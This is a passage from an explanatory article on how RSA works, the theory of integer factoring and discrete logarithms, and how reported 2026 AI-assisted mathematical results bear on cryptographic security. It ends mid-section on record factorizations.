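# Fast integer factoring by AI and its consequences for cryptography

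## How RSA works and what "fast factoring" can mean

RSA is a public-key cryptosystem, a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages and sign documents over a network where anyone may be listening. It is named after its inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who described it in 1977 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. Clifford Cocks had worked out an equivalent system in 1973 at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which kept it secret until 1997. Every RSA key contains a large public number, the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who factors the modulus, which means recovering those primes, can read messages meant for the key's owner and sign in the owner's name.

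The common size today is RSA-2048, with a modulus of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Nobody has published a practical way to factor a number of that size on an ordinary computer. AI systems now help with research mathematics, and in late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048. When Business Standard reported on the rumour, no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break.

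### Secret keys and public keys

In the older kind of encryption, the sender scrambles a message with a secret key and the receiver unscrambles it with the same key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the usual cipher for web traffic, works this way. It is fast, but both parties need the key before they start. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that this requires a private transaction before every private conversation, typically a courier carrying a key. The number of keys also grows quickly because each pair of people needs its own. A thousand people who all want to talk in pairs need 499,500 keys.

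Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a solution in 1976. Each user has two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Diffie and Hellman had no working example of such a pair, and RSA supplied one.

Public-key cryptography does two jobs. The first is key establishment, in which two parties agree on a secret key over an open network. RSA is slow compared with a cipher like AES, so in practice the sender uses it only to send a short random key, and a symmetric cipher does the rest. The 1977 paper already suggested this arrangement, with the Data Encryption Standard of the time as the fast cipher. (Diffie and Hellman had a different technique for the same job, in which both sides compute a common key and neither sends it.)

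RSA's other use is digital signatures. The owner applies the private key to a message, and anyone can check the result with the public key. The signature depends on the message as well as the signer, so nobody can copy it from one document to another. It also settles disputes about who produced a message, which a shared secret key can't do because anyone holding that key could have produced it.

Signatures also help users check who owns a public key. Without that check, an intruder could pass off his own public key as a bank's, and customers would encrypt their messages to him. Rivest and colleagues proposed a trusted directory that signs every public key it gives out, so that each user has to obtain only the directory's own key in person. The modern version is the certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, person or device. Browsers come with the public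 keys of the organisations that issue certificates.

### A toy key

Take the primes $p = 61$ and $q = 53$. The modulus is

$$N = 61 \times 53 = 3233.$$

The owner also computes $(p-1)(q-1) = 60 \times 52 = 3120$ and keeps it secret. The owner then picks a public exponent $e$ that has no factor in common with 3120, say $e = 17$, and finds the number $d$ for which $e \times d$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3120. Here $d = 2753$, because $17 \times 2753 = 46{,}801 = 15 \times 3120 + 1$. The public key is the pair (3233, 17) and the private key is 2753.

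To encrypt the number 65, the sender raises it to the 17th power and keeps the remainder after division by 3233. There is no need to write out the enormous number $65^{17}$, since the sender can square repeatedly and reduce at every step (the sign $\equiv$ means "leaves the same remainder on division by 3233"):

$$65^2 \equiv 992,\quad 65^4 \equiv 1232,\quad 65^8 \equiv 1547,\quad 65^{16} \equiv 789,$$

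$$65^{17} \equiv 789 \times 65 \equiv 2790.$$

The ciphertext is 2790. The owner computes $2790^{2753}$ in the same way and gets 65 back. This works because, by Euler's theorem, the 3120th power of any number that shares no factor with 3233 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3233. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 46,801, which equals 15 × 3120 + 1. The first 15 × 3120 factors multiply to give remainder 1, so the result is the original message.

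Signing uses the two exponents in the opposite order. The owner signs 65 by computing $65^{2753} \equiv 588$ and sends both numbers. Anyone can check that $588^{17} \equiv 65$. If somebody changes the 65 to a 66 on the way, the check fails. The bare arithmetic has weaknesses, so real encryption software pads the message with random data, and real signing software signs a short fingerprint of the document (a hash) instead of the document itself.

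Now the attack. An outsider knows 3233 and 17 and tries the primes in order: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The sixteenth, 53, divides 3233 and gives 61 as the other factor. The outsider can then compute 3120 exactly as the owner did and look for $d$ with Euclid's algorithm, the schoolbook procedure for greatest common divisors:

$$3120 = 183 \times 17 + 9,\qquad 17 = 9 + 8,\qquad 9 = 8 + 1.$$

Working back up through these lines gives $1 = 2 \times 3120 - 367 \times 17$. So $d$ is $-367$, which is equivalent modulo 3120 to $3120 - 367 = 2753$. This step is quick at any key size, so factoring is the only obstacle. Once the outsider has factored the modulus, they can compute the owner's private key and use it to produce signatures that no mathematical check can distinguish from the owner's.

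The reverse also holds. Rivest and colleagues showed that anyone who learns 3120 can factor the modulus: $p + q = 3233 - 3120 + 1 = 114$, then $(p-q)^2 = 114^2 - 4 \times 3233 = 64$, so the primes differ by 8 and must be 61 and 53. Knowing $d$ is also enough to factor it. They could not prove that every way of reading RSA messages would also reveal the factors. Factoring the modulus is enough to break RSA, but someone might find a way to undo the 17th power without learning the primes.

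### Schemes that rest on other problems

Many systems have already moved from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography. Its private key is a whole number, and its public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. An attacker has to work out the private key from the public key, which is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two newer standards, ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They use more bandwidth. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with ML-KEM-768, compared with 64 bytes for the elliptic-curve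 scheme X25519. None of these schemes relies on factoring being hard, so a fast factoring method alone would not break them.

That does not make them safe. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA "might" be fine as a stopgap (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He bases this on the wording of the official advice, and neither agency has confirmed it. In a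 joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies denied any immediate and widespread threat from recent AI advances (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*).

### Why size protects the key

Making an RSA-2048 key is easy for a computer. It picks random numbers of about 309 digits and tests them until it has two primes. The tests are quick because they don't involve factoring. Multiplying the two primes by the method taught in school takes fewer than 100,000 single-digit multiplications.

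Factoring the product by trial division is infeasible. The smaller prime could be anywhere up to about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, and there are roughly $2.5 \times 10^{305}$ primes below that. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ primes per second would need about $10^{280}$ years to try them all. Checking a proposed factor, however, takes only one division.

Computer scientists describe this gap by how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of its input, which for factoring is the number of digits or bits in the modulus, not its value. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. RSA encryption does so. According to Rivest and colleagues, the time per block grows no faster than the cube of the number of digits, so when the key length doubles, encryption takes at most eight times as long. Trial division is not polynomial,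 since adding two digits to the modulus multiplies the work by ten, and doubling the length squares it. The running time of the number field sieve, the best published method for large moduli, grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than that of trial division.

Statements of this sort are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They leave out constant factors and don't directly measure the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit modulus. To show how much this matters, the table compares three invented formulas for the number of operations needed to factor a modulus of $b$ bits. None of them describes a real factoring method. The entries are rounded to powers of two ($2^{10}$ is about a thousand).

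| Length of modulus | $b^3$ | $b^{12}$ | $2^{\sqrt{b}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | $2^{33}$ | $2^{132}$ | $2^{45}$ |
| 32,768 bits | $2^{45}$ | $2^{180}$ | $2^{181}$ |
| 1,048,576 bits | $2^{60}$ | $2^{240}$ | $2^{1024}$ |

The first two formulas are polynomial and the last is not. At 2,048 bits, the $b^{12}$ method would take about 170 trillion years on a machine doing a billion billion operations a second, while the $2^{\sqrt{b}}$ method would take about half a day on a single computer doing a billion operations a second. The polynomial method becomes faster only at around 32,000 bits, where both are too slow to be useful. An attacker therefore cares about the entry in the 2,048-bit row, because polynomial time is neither enough to break RSA-2048 nor necessary for it.

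### Three things that headlines call a breakthrough

Sometimes the news is that somebody has factored a larger number than anyone had before. In 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number (a modulus published as a test, with its factors kept secret). The previous record was RSA-250, from 2020. Lu gave hardly any details of his method beyond a claim about paper and pencil. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he had tried primes at random, which can't be right, since there are about $3 \times 10^{127}$ primes of 130 digits. More usefully, the article reports an estimate from Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. On that estimate, existing methods could explain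 the result. RSA-260 has fewer than half as many bits as a 2,048-bit modulus, and the computation needed to factor a modulus rises steeply with its length.

Factoring records matter over decades. In 1977 Rivest and colleagues recommended 200-digit moduli and calculated that factoring one with the fastest method they knew would take 3.8 billion years, at a microsecond per operation. Better algorithms and faster computers have since made it possible to factor numbers well over 200 digits long. But that kind of progress comes in steps, and longer keys can keep ahead of it.

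A second kind of headline concerns an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size than that of any earlier one, but which is useless at the sizes people use. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with an unreleased Claude model, for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is asymptotically faster than previous methods, but Anthropic says in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) that it is "dramatically slower" than them at real key sizes.

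The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, described the computation required as "galactic" in scale. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. The same article explains that the new method's improvement is "asymptotic", meaning that it gains on older methods only as the size of each building block in the lattice grows. Both standards fix that size at 256 and use more blocks in their stronger versions, so moving to a longer key never reaches the range where the new method outperforms the old ones.

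Such results are not harmless. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group expects improvements to the attack soon, and Anthropic says its long-term confidence in structured lattices has gone down. A factoring method that takes $b^{12}$ steps would probably get a similar reception. It would not break any RSA key, but it would show that factoring has exploitable structure that nobody had seen, and many people and AI systems would immediately start trying to lower the exponent.

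The last of the three meanings is a method that factors 2,048-bit numbers cheaply on existing computers. Only this one puts today's RSA traffic and signatures at risk, and it is the one that matters for the rest of the argument. The risk depends on how cheap the method is. If each key took a month on a national supercomputer, a government could attack a handful of valuable keys, and ordinary websites would hardly be affected. If each key took an hour on rented machines, no RSA-2048 key would be worth relying on. The method's growth rate isn't enough to tell which case applies. Somebody has to work out the number of operations, the memory and the hardware needed at 2,048 bits, or run the method on a real key and show the factors.

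Could a method exist that factors 2,048-bit numbers with little computation, and if so, could an AI system find it? If one did, which parts of secure communication would stop working, and which would still work?

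## What theory says about how hard factoring is

Nobody has proved that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus must be slow. People trust RSA because mathematicians have looked for a fast method since 1977, and the best published algorithm, the number field sieve, is still far too slow at that size. The rate at which its running time grows with the size of the modulus has barely improved since the early 1990s.

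Most whole numbers are much easier to factor than RSA moduli. Bernstein (2006) notes in *Integer factorization* that more than 70% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. RSA moduli are hard to factor because they have only two prime factors, each hundreds of digits long. Arjen Lenstra's survey of factoring methods separates those that work quickly with luck, for instance when one prime is small, from general-purpose methods, which work regardless of luck. Such luck is very unlikely when both primes are large and random, so the general-purpose methods are the ones that matter for RSA.

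### A congruence of squares

According to *Rigorous Analysis of a Randomised Number Field Sieve* (2018), modern factoring algorithms first find a congruence of squares, a pair of numbers $x$ and $y$ whose squares leave the same remainder on division by $N$. $N$ then divides $x^2 - y^2 = (x-y)(x+y)$. Unless $N$ divides $x-y$ or $x+y$, one of its two primes divides $x-y$ and the other divides $x+y$. Euclid's algorithm then finds the primes by computing the greatest common divisor (gcd) of $N$ with each of these numbers.

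Take $N = 1649$, whose square root is a little under 41, and start squaring from there:

$$41^2 = 1649 + 32,\qquad 42^2 = 1649 + 115,\qquad 43^2 = 1649 + 200.$$

None of the remainders 32, 115 and 200 is a square. But $32 \times 200 = 6400 = 80^2$, so $(41 \times 43)^2$ leaves the same remainder as $80^2$. Since $41 \times 43 = 1763$ leaves 114, this gives

$$114^2 \equiv 80^2 \pmod{1649},\qquad \gcd(114 - 80,\ 1649) = 17.$$

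The other factor is $1649 / 17 = 97$. Pierre de Fermat's 17th-century method tries numbers until one leaves a remainder that is a square. The 17th number tried, 57, is the first to do so, since $57^2 = 1649 + 40^2$. Combining remainders took three tries, and for large $N$ the difference is enormous.

Factoring the remainders shows which ones to combine: $32 = 2^5$, $115 = 5 \times 23$ and $200 = 2^3 \times 5^2$. A number is a square exactly when every exponent in its prime factorization is even. The exponent of 2 is odd in both 32 and 200, so it is even in their product. The remainder 115 can't be used because no other remainder on the list is divisible by 23.

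A practical method therefore keeps only smooth numbers, those whose prime factors all lie below a chosen bound. If there are $k$ primes below the bound, any $k+1$ smooth remainders include some whose product is a square. A computer finds them by recording each prime's exponent as 0 (even) or 1 (odd) and solving a system of linear equations. When $N$ is a product of two primes, roughly half of the resulting congruences are useless because $N$ divides $x-y$ or $x+y$. When that happens, the program tries another combination.

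### From the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve

Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve of 1981 applies this recipe to very long lists of remainders. Its main trick is to avoid division. The prime 5 divides $x^2 - 1649$ exactly when $x$ leaves remainder 2 or 3 on division by 5, so it divides the entries for $x = 42, 43, 47, 48, 52, 53$ and so on. The program marks those positions, does the same for every other small prime, and keeps the positions with enough marks.

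Raising the bound makes more remainders smooth, but the program then needs more smooth remainders and has a larger system of equations to solve. The length of the remainders matters even more. As a rough rule, the chance that a random number is smooth is $u^{-u}$, where $u$ is the length of the number divided by the length of the bound. With a 40-bit bound, a 1,000-bit number has about one chance in $10^{35}$ of being smooth, and a 500-bit number about one in $10^{14}$. For an RSA-2048 modulus, the quadratic sieve produces remainders of slightly more than 1,024 bits.

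The number field sieve works with smaller numbers than earlier sieves do. *Number Field Sieve with Provable Complexity* (2020) dates the idea to John Pollard in 1988 and mentions an early success, the factorization of the ninth Fermat number, $2^{512}+1$. That number has a special form, but papers from the early 1990s extended the method to general numbers. The method has four stages.

The first is polynomial selection. The program looks for a whole number $m$ and a polynomial $f$ such that $f(m)$ is a multiple of $N$. One way is to write $N$ in base $m$. In base 11 the digits of 1649 are 1, 2, 6 and 10, which gives

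$$f(x) = x^3 + 2x^2 + 6x + 10,\qquad f(11) = 1649.$$

Let $\alpha$ be a root of $f$, so $f(\alpha) = 0$. Since $f(11)$ also leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1649, replacing $\alpha$ with 11 turns any true equation built from $\alpha$ and whole numbers into a true statement about remainders. Sums and products in the larger number system that contains $\alpha$ (a number field) therefore have counterparts among ordinary remainders.

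The next step is sieving, in which the program searches for pairs $(a, b)$ that make both $a - 11b$ and a number called the norm of $a - b\alpha$ smooth. The norm here is $a^3 + 2a^2b + 6ab^2 + 10b^3$. The pair $(-1, 1)$ gives $-12$ and $5$, both smooth. This stage splits easily into independent pieces, and Lenstra's survey describes how to run such work on loosely connected computers over the Internet.

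The program then uses linear algebra to find a set of pairs whose product is a square in both number systems. Smooth norms don't quite guarantee a square in the number field, so the program adds tests that Leonard Adleman proposed. Finally, it computes the two square roots and substitutes $m$ for $\alpha$ in one of them, which gives a congruence of squares.

Two short numbers are more likely to both be smooth than one number twice as long. By the $u^{-u}$ rule, two 500-bit numbers are both smooth about once in $10^{27}$ tries, compared with once in $10^{35}$ for a single 1,000-bit number. With a polynomial of degree 6, $m$ and the coefficients for RSA-2048 need only about 293 bits each.

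### The cost formula

Number theorists state these costs in L-notation:

$$L_N[a, b] = \exp\left(b\,(\ln N)^a\,(\ln \ln N)^{1-a}\right).$$

The exponent $a$ matters most for very large numbers. With $a = 0$ the formula reduces to $(\ln N)^b$, which is polynomial in the length of $N$, and with $a = 1$ it reduces to $N^b$, which is exponential in that length. The quadratic sieve has $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1$. The number field sieve has $a = 1/3$ and $b = \sqrt[3]{64/9}$, about 1.923. Both values of $b$ include a correction term, $o(1)$, that shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

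The exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/3 because the number field sieve works with smaller numbers. If the numbers that must be smooth grow like an L-function with exponent $s$, the best smoothness bound gives a total running time with exponent $s/2$. Remainders near $\sqrt{N}$ have $s = 1$. The number field sieve reduces $s$ to 2/3 by slowly raising the degree of its polynomial as $N$ grows. A sieve of this kind with exponent 1/4 would need numbers with $s = 1/2$, and nobody has published a way to produce them for general moduli.

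Without the $o(1)$ term, the formula gives about $2^{79}$ for an 829-bit modulus, the size of RSA-250, and about $2^{117}$ for 2,048 bits. The missing term can change either figure by a large factor, so neither is a count of machine operations. The ratio between them is more informative, though still approximate: RSA-2048 takes about $2^{38}$ times as much work as RSA-250, or some 230 billion times. By the same calculation, RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, close to Thomé's estimate of three times. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits multiplies the work by about four million.

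The exponent of 1/3 is more than thirty years old. Don Coppersmith lowered the constant to about 1.902 in 1993, but that reduces the figure for RSA-2048 by little more than one bit.

### What mathematicians have proved about these methods

The running-time formula for the number field sieve depends on the assumption that the numbers in the sieve are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. This agrees well with practice, but nobody had proved it, and the best proven bound for factoring was much weaker. In *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*, Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance (1992) gave a randomized algorithm and proved that its expected running time is at most $L_N[1/2, 1+o(1)]$. They noted that the quadratic sieve and several other practical methods probably satisfied the same bound, but theirs was the first algorithm proved to do so.

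*Rigorous Analysis of a Randomised Number Field Sieve* partly proves a running time with exponent 1/3. It describes a sieve with extra randomness and proves how long the sieve takes to find congruences of squares. It gives evidence, but no proof, that these congruences produce useful factors.

Algorithms that make no random choices have even weaker guarantees. *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices* (Gao and Feng, 2025) cites a method by David Harvey with a proven running time of about $N^{1/5}$, which is exponential in the number of digits of $N$.

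On 25 November 2026, Google Research posted six mathematics papers on GitHub that claim to improve both kinds of guarantee. Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model, wrote them. The main factoring paper claims an expected time of $L_N[1/3, 105]$ with no unproven assumptions, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). The algorithm makes random choices, so its running time varies, but its answers are always correct because it tests every factor for primality and checks that their product is $N$. A companion paper claims the first subexponential method that makes no random choices and needs no unproven hypothesis, according to 杨's *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (2026).

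The constant 105 is why none of this threatens a real key. The table evaluates each bound at 2,048 bits, leaving out smaller terms.

| Method | Bound | Status of the bound | At 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | $N^{1/2}$ | proven | $2^{1024}$ |
| Harvey, no random choices | $N^{1/5}$ | proven | $2^{410}$ |
| Lenstra and Pomerance | $L_N[1/2, 1]$ | proven | $2^{146}$ |
| Google, with random choices | $L_N[1/3, 105]$ | proof claimed in 2026 | $2^{6382}$ |
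| Number field sieve | $L_N[1/3, 1.923]$ | heuristic | $2^{117}$ |

At this size Google's bound is far worse than trial division. It drops below trial division only at around 45,000 bits, and below the 1992 bound only at around 60 trillion bits, when the modulus would fill more than seven terabytes. The bound is an upper limit, so the algorithm may run faster, but the paper contains no practical comparison showing an advantage on cryptographic keys.

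In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, likewise said that the papers prove the complexity of the existing sieve and offer no faster attack, so the basis for recommended key lengths stays the same. Infobae reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the work an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption.

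The proof also needs checking. Google's documentation describes a complete formalization in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof, but Google had not released the files when Exame wrote about the paper. Леви's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* cites R&D World's report that no one had independently checked the proof. If the proof is correct, it will confirm the growth rate that practitioners have assumed since the early 1990s.

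### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread, was also proved in November 2026. The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) extends it to primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7. An attacker on RSA needs to find two particular primes, and the hypothesis describes only how primes are distributed in bulk, although news stories often connect it with cryptography because both involve primes.

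A proof of GRH would make many conditional theorems unconditional. For example, it would guarantee that for any prime $p$, a program can quickly find a small number that is not a square modulo $p$ without making random choices. In 1976 Gary Miller used GRH to give a fast primality test with no randomness, although an unconditional test has existed since 2002. In factoring, researchers in the 1980s used GRH to prove a bound of $L_N[1/2, 1]$, which Lenstra and Pomerance then proved without GRH.

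*Rigorous Analysis of a Randomised Number Field Sieve* says that even assuming GRH, nobody had an analysis showing that any substantial part of the standard number field sieve finishes. Proving GRH is also unlikely to lead to faster attacks, because anyone could have run an algorithm whose speed depends on GRH before the proof existed and seen it factor numbers. A proof adds certainty about such an algorithm but doesn't change its speed. The techniques in the proof could still suggest a new factoring method, but nobody has published one based on them.

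Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, produced with the company's Claude model. He said the method also proves GRH, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which does not mention GRH.

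Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that a reviewer named Sutherland confirmed proofs of five listed statements, including some related to GRH. The classical hypothesis has a formal certificate from the Lean community, while GRH has Alpöge's claim and some supporting checks. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for the classical problem.

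### Could factoring be easy?

All the bounds so far are upper bounds, which limit how long a known method takes. A lower bound would show that every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain amount of time. No one has proved a lower bound that comes close to ruling out a fast method for factoring on an ordinary computer.

Complexity theory can at least place factoring among other problems. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those for which every "no" has one. Factoring becomes a yes-or-no question when we ask whether $N$ has a prime factor no larger than $k$. Someone who could answer this for any $k$ could find the smaller prime of an RSA-2048 modulus in about 1,024 questions,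 halving the range each time.

Factoring, posed as the question of whether a number has a prime factor no larger than a given bound, lies in both NP and co-NP because a yes or a no answer has a short proof. For example, the factor 17 proves that 1649 has a prime factor no larger than 20. To prove that 1649 has no prime factor of 16 or less, it is enough to give the complete factorization $17 \times 97$ and check that both numbers are prime.

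Most researchers doubt that factoring is NP-complete, because if it were, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which few complexity theorists believe. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP and prove that P equals NP. So although a fast factoring method would break RSA, researchers would not expect it to solve the hard scheduling and packing problems that are NP-complete.

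If P equals NP, factoring has a polynomial-time method. A proof that it has none would therefore also prove that P differs from NP and settle the most famous open problem in computer science. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs that VP and VNP, two related algebraic classes, are different. Infobae describes the VP versus VNP problem as a step towards P versus NP. Even if the proofs are right, they don't give a lower bound for factoring.

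There are some reasons to think a fast classical method might exist. Linear programming and primality testing, like factoring, were known to be in both NP and co-NP before anyone found polynomial-time algorithms for them. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm also factors integers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, which puts factoring in the class BQP. The algorithm exploits a structure in factoring that has not been found in NP-complete problems. None of this shows that an ordinary computer can exploit that structure too.

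The main evidence that no fast factoring method exists is that experts have failed to find one. This is real evidence, but it comes from a fairly small community using the mathematics of its time.

### Breaking RSA without factoring

Rivest and colleagues could not prove that undoing RSA's public exponent is as hard as factoring, and nobody has proved it since. Such a proof does exist for a close relative of RSA, Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme, in which the sender encrypts by squaring. An attacker with a machine that finds square roots modulo $N$ could use it to factor $N$. The attacker picks a random $x$, gives the machine $x^2$ and gets back some root $y$. The machine has no information about which root the attacker started from, so about half the time $y$ is neither $x$ nor $-x$ modulo $N$, and $\gcd(x - y, N)$ is a prime factor of $N$. This is the congruence of squares again. The same argument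 shows that an owner who decrypts whatever strangers send and returns the results will soon give away the key.

Some evidence suggests that undoing the exponent in RSA is a different problem from factoring. In 2007 Antoine Joux, David Naccache and Emmanuel Thomé showed that undoing the exponent can take less work than factoring if the attacker can first query a device that applies the private key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a recent attack in this setting by researchers at UC San Diego and Inria Nancy. At 2,048 bits, the attack lowers the work from $2^{112}$, the usual round figure for factoring, to $2^{90}$.

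The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to send billions of queries to a device that will process any number without the padding that ordinary RSA software adds. Some privacy services and hardware security modules do use RSA in this raw form. The attack still takes $2^{90}$ operations, which is a huge computation, but it shows that breaking RSA is at most as hard as factoring and is easier in some uses.

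### Discrete logarithms

Diffie-Hellman key exchange relies on the difficulty of a different problem, computing discrete logarithms. The attacker knows a prime $p$, a base $g$ and the remainder when $g^x$ is divided by $p$, and has to find $x$. Nobody has proved in general that a fast factoring method would solve this problem. In practice, researchers have applied ideas from each problem to the other, because both can be attacked using smooth numbers.

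Suppose $p = 83$ and $g = 2$, and the attacker wants the logarithm of 31. Two powers of 2 leave smooth remainders:

$$2^7 \equiv 45 = 3^2 \times 5,\qquad 2^{17} \equiv 15 = 3 \times 5.$$

Logarithms turn products into sums, so $2\log 3 + \log 5 = 7$ and $\log 3 + \log 5 = 17$. The powers of 2 repeat after 82 steps, so the attacker works with logarithms modulo 82. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\log 3 = -10$, which is 72 modulo 82. The attacker then multiplies 31 by powers of 2 until the result is smooth, which happens at $31 \times 2^4 \equiv 81 = 3^4$. Hence $\log 31 = 4 \times 72 - 4 = 284$, which is 38 modulo 82. As a check, $2^{38}$ leaves remainder 31.

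In 1993 Daniel Gordon adapted the number field sieve to discrete logarithms modulo a prime. The adapted algorithm also uses sieving and linear algebra, and the exponent in its running time is again 1/3. An improvement in factoring that came from finding smooth numbers more easily would therefore probably weaken traditional Diffie–Hellman as well.

This approach has not carried over to elliptic curves. A point on a curve doesn't factor into small points, so an attacker has nothing to use in place of small primes. Researchers have found shortcuts for some special families of curves, which standards avoid. For other curves, the number of steps in the best published attacks on ordinary computers is about the square root of the number of points, or roughly $2^{128}$ for a 256-bit curve. This is why elliptic-curve keys can be so much shorter than RSA keys. It also means that even if Valsorda's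 inference about broken 256-bit curves is right, we could not conclude anything about factoring from it alone.

Progress on discrete logarithms hasn't always carried over to factoring either. In 2013 Joux lowered the exponent from 1/3 to about 1/4 for finite fields of small characteristic, which are number systems where adding 1 to itself a few times gives 0. Within months he and three colleagues had a heuristic method for these fields that runs in almost polynomial time. This is the closest precedent for a sudden collapse in the difficulty of factoring. But the method relies on algebra specific to those fields, and more than a decade later nobody has published a version that works for whole numbers. One of Google's six papers improves the proven bounds for fields of fixed characteristic. 杨 points out that cryptographers stopped relying on small-characteristic fields after 2014, and that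 the paper doesn't affect the prime fields or elliptic curves in use.

### Minicrypt

The failure of every form of public-key encryption would be more drastic than fast factoring. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo, sets out five worlds we might be living in and describes what would remain after such a failure. The essay is about average cases because a random key is safe only if typical instances of a problem are hard, not just a few.

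In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something nearly as strong is true, and almost no cryptography is possible. In Heuristica, NP contains hard problems, but the hard instances are difficult to find. In Pessiland, people can generate hard instances but not together with their solutions, so cryptography still isn't possible. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs, but no public-key encryption. Cryptomania has both. Internet security depends on our living in Cryptomania, though nobody has proved even that one-way functions exist.

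Much of cryptography is still possible in Minicrypt. Theorists have shown that any one-way function is enough to build symmetric encryption, codes that detect tampering, and digital signatures. It may be surprising that signatures are possible, since they use a public and a private key, but a simple scheme by Leslie Lamport shows how they work. To sign a 256-bit fingerprint of a document, the signer prepares two secret random numbers for each bit, 512 in all, and publishes the hash of each one. The signer then reveals the first number for each bit that is 0 and the second for each bit that is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and check the results against the published list. A forger would have to reverse the hash function to find the numbers still hidden.

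Each Lamport key is safe for only one signature. Ralph Merkle showed how to combine many of these keys into one short public key by hashing them in a tree. SLH-DSA, the hash-based signature standard NIST published in 2024, builds on these ideas. Its security doesn't depend on assumptions about factoring, discrete logarithms or lattices.

Minicrypt lacks key establishment. Merkle also had an early scheme for this, in which one party sends a large batch of puzzles, the other solves one at random, and an eavesdropper has to solve about half of them to find out which. If the honest parties each do $2^{30}$ steps of work, the eavesdropper needs about $2^{60}$. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no scheme built only from an ideal hash function can improve on this squared gap, which is too small for general use. Two strangers in Minicrypt could still check each other's signatures,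 but to agree on a secret they would need a courier or a third party who already shares a key with each of them.

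## Record factorizations and what they cost

In September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit challenge number, the largest that anyone has publicly factored. It is less than half as long as an RSA-2048 modulus. Records like this are the best evidence of how much computing factoring takes in practice, because anyone can check the answer and the teams usually publish how much they used.

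RSA Laboratories started the series in 1991 with a list of moduli and cash prizes. Cook points out in *New RSA number factored* that the names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-768 has 768 bits and is smaller than RSA-260, which has 260 digits and 862 bits.

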